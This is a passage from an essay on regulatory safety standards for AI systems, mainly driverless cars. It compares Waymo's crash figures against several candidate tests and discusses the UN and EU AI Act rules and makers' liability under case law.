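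Under one of the draft principles, vehicles should operate only in conditions they are designed for, recognise when they might exceed those limits, and have a fallback plan for that. The draft also rules out a disproportionate increase in risk for any group of road users. Minai's standard of behaviour acceptable to almost everyone lacks this protection.

International rules are moving the same way. UN News (2026) reported in June that a new UN regulation would require automated driving systems to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and that its supporters included China, the European Union, Japan and the United States. Manufacturers would have to support their safety claims with simulations, track tests and trials on real roads. The regulation is not yet in force. Under a United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July, it will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more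 than a fifth of the participating parties object.

### Three tests of a driverless car

Crash figures from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, show how much the choice of standard matters. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. For every 100 injury crashes those drivers would have had over the same distance, Waymo's cars still had 18.

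| Test | What the 18 crashes show | What else we need to know |
|---|---|---|
| No avoidable crash | The car fails if even one was avoidable | Whether a flawless driver would have avoided each crash |
| No worse than a competent human | The car probably passes | How many crashes careful drivers would have had |
| As good as this system could be | Nothing by themselves | What the same car could achieve with better settings or software |

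Even a flawless driver would not have avoided all 18 crashes. Some may have involved a careless driver hitting a stationary Waymo from behind, and being "involved in" a crash doesn't mean causing it. But at least one was very likely avoidable, so the car almost certainly fails a test that allows no avoidable crashes. The result would be the same with 80 crashes or with 2, which makes the test nearly useless for deciding which cars to allow, though it is useful for investigating individual crashes.

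The comparison with people is more favourable, but Waymo's figure isn't quite a test of the British standard, because the comparison group includes people who drive tired, distracted or drunk in similar places. Careful and competent drivers would have had fewer than 100 crashes, but it seems unlikely that they would have had fewer than 18 (more than 82% fewer than the comparison group), which they would need to beat Waymo. According to *Automated vehicles*, human error contributed to 88% of recorded collisions in Great Britain in 2020, but careful drivers also make errors, and other people's errors injure them.

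An average can also hide a weakness. A car could have few injuries overall and still be worse than a competent person at obeying a police officer's hand signals. The British draft covers this by listing interaction with emergency services separately. An earlier Waymo analysis, covering 56.7 million miles up to January 2025, found 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 82% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. In that data, the gains did not come at the expense of people outside the car.

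Another test compares a car's record with the best record that car could achieve. If an available software update would cut the 18 crashes to 12, Waymo's cars fall short by 6, however much safer than human drivers they are. If nothing would reduce the crashes, they pass. A car that had 150 crashes and could not be improved would also pass, though nobody should let it carry passengers. This test is therefore a bad basis for authorising a car, but it gives the maker a reason to keep improving one that already outperforms human drivers.

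Whether the government is right to worry about delay depends on how safe the cars already are. Suppose a fleet would replace human drivers who have 100 injury crashes a year, and waiting two years would produce a fleet that has 9. If today's fleet would have 18, waiting means 164 extra crashes, and the better fleet would take about 18 years to make up for them, even assuming that today's fleet could not be updated in the meantime. If today's fleet would have 95, waiting means 10 extra crashes, and the better fleet would make up for them in less than two months. A regulator could sensibly approve a fleet like Waymo's without waiting for perfection, but insist on waiting when a fleet is barely safer than human drivers.

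### An appropriate level of accuracy

The European Union's AI Act applies to many kinds of system, so it can't rely on a single human comparison. Under Article 15, high-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" for their purpose, and their makers must state that level in the instructions for use. The Act came into force in August 2024, and most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these rules until as late as December 2027 for many systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

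The Act ties its requirements to the generally acknowledged state of the art, so "appropriate" means roughly what good systems of the same kind can do, not perfection. This standard will rise as systems improve. It could still be too low for a task that every existing system does badly, which is why the Act separately requires makers to manage risks and provide for human oversight.

Accuracy is also only part of what matters. The hypothetical medical assistant could become more accurate without helping its patients, so a regulator who looked only at accuracy might reward an improvement that doesn't benefit them.

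### Holding the maker to more than the machine can do

If ought implies can, a driverless car that can't see well enough in fog has no duty to drive well in it, but its maker can still have a duty not to send it out. The British draft makes the regulated body behind the vehicle, not the vehicle itself, responsible for meeting the principles. That body can withhold the car, restrict it to clear weather or fit better sensors, so it can meet the principles even when the car can't drive well in fog. Similarly, the farmer in *Vaughan v Menlove* may have been unable to judge the risk of fire himself, but he could have listened to his neighbours or moved the hay.

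A maker can always meet a demanding standard by selling nothing, but that doesn't make the standard a good one. If regulators had allowed only cars that never had an avoidable crash, Waymo could have complied by running no taxis, and the 82 crashes its taxis prevented would have happened. How strict to be about permitting a system therefore depends on what people will use instead. The coding agent's company loses little by being strict because it has an engineer whose work is worth 6, but a patient with no access to a doctor may lose a great deal from a strict standard.

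Liability rules can be stricter than the rules on whether a system may be used. The learner driver in *Nettleship v Weston* was allowed on the road but was still held liable by the standard of a competent driver. Lawmakers could treat AI systems the same way, letting an imperfect system operate under supervision but making its maker pay for the damage when it does worse than a competent person would have. The maker would then have a financial reason to improve the system, and the public could use it before it was flawless.
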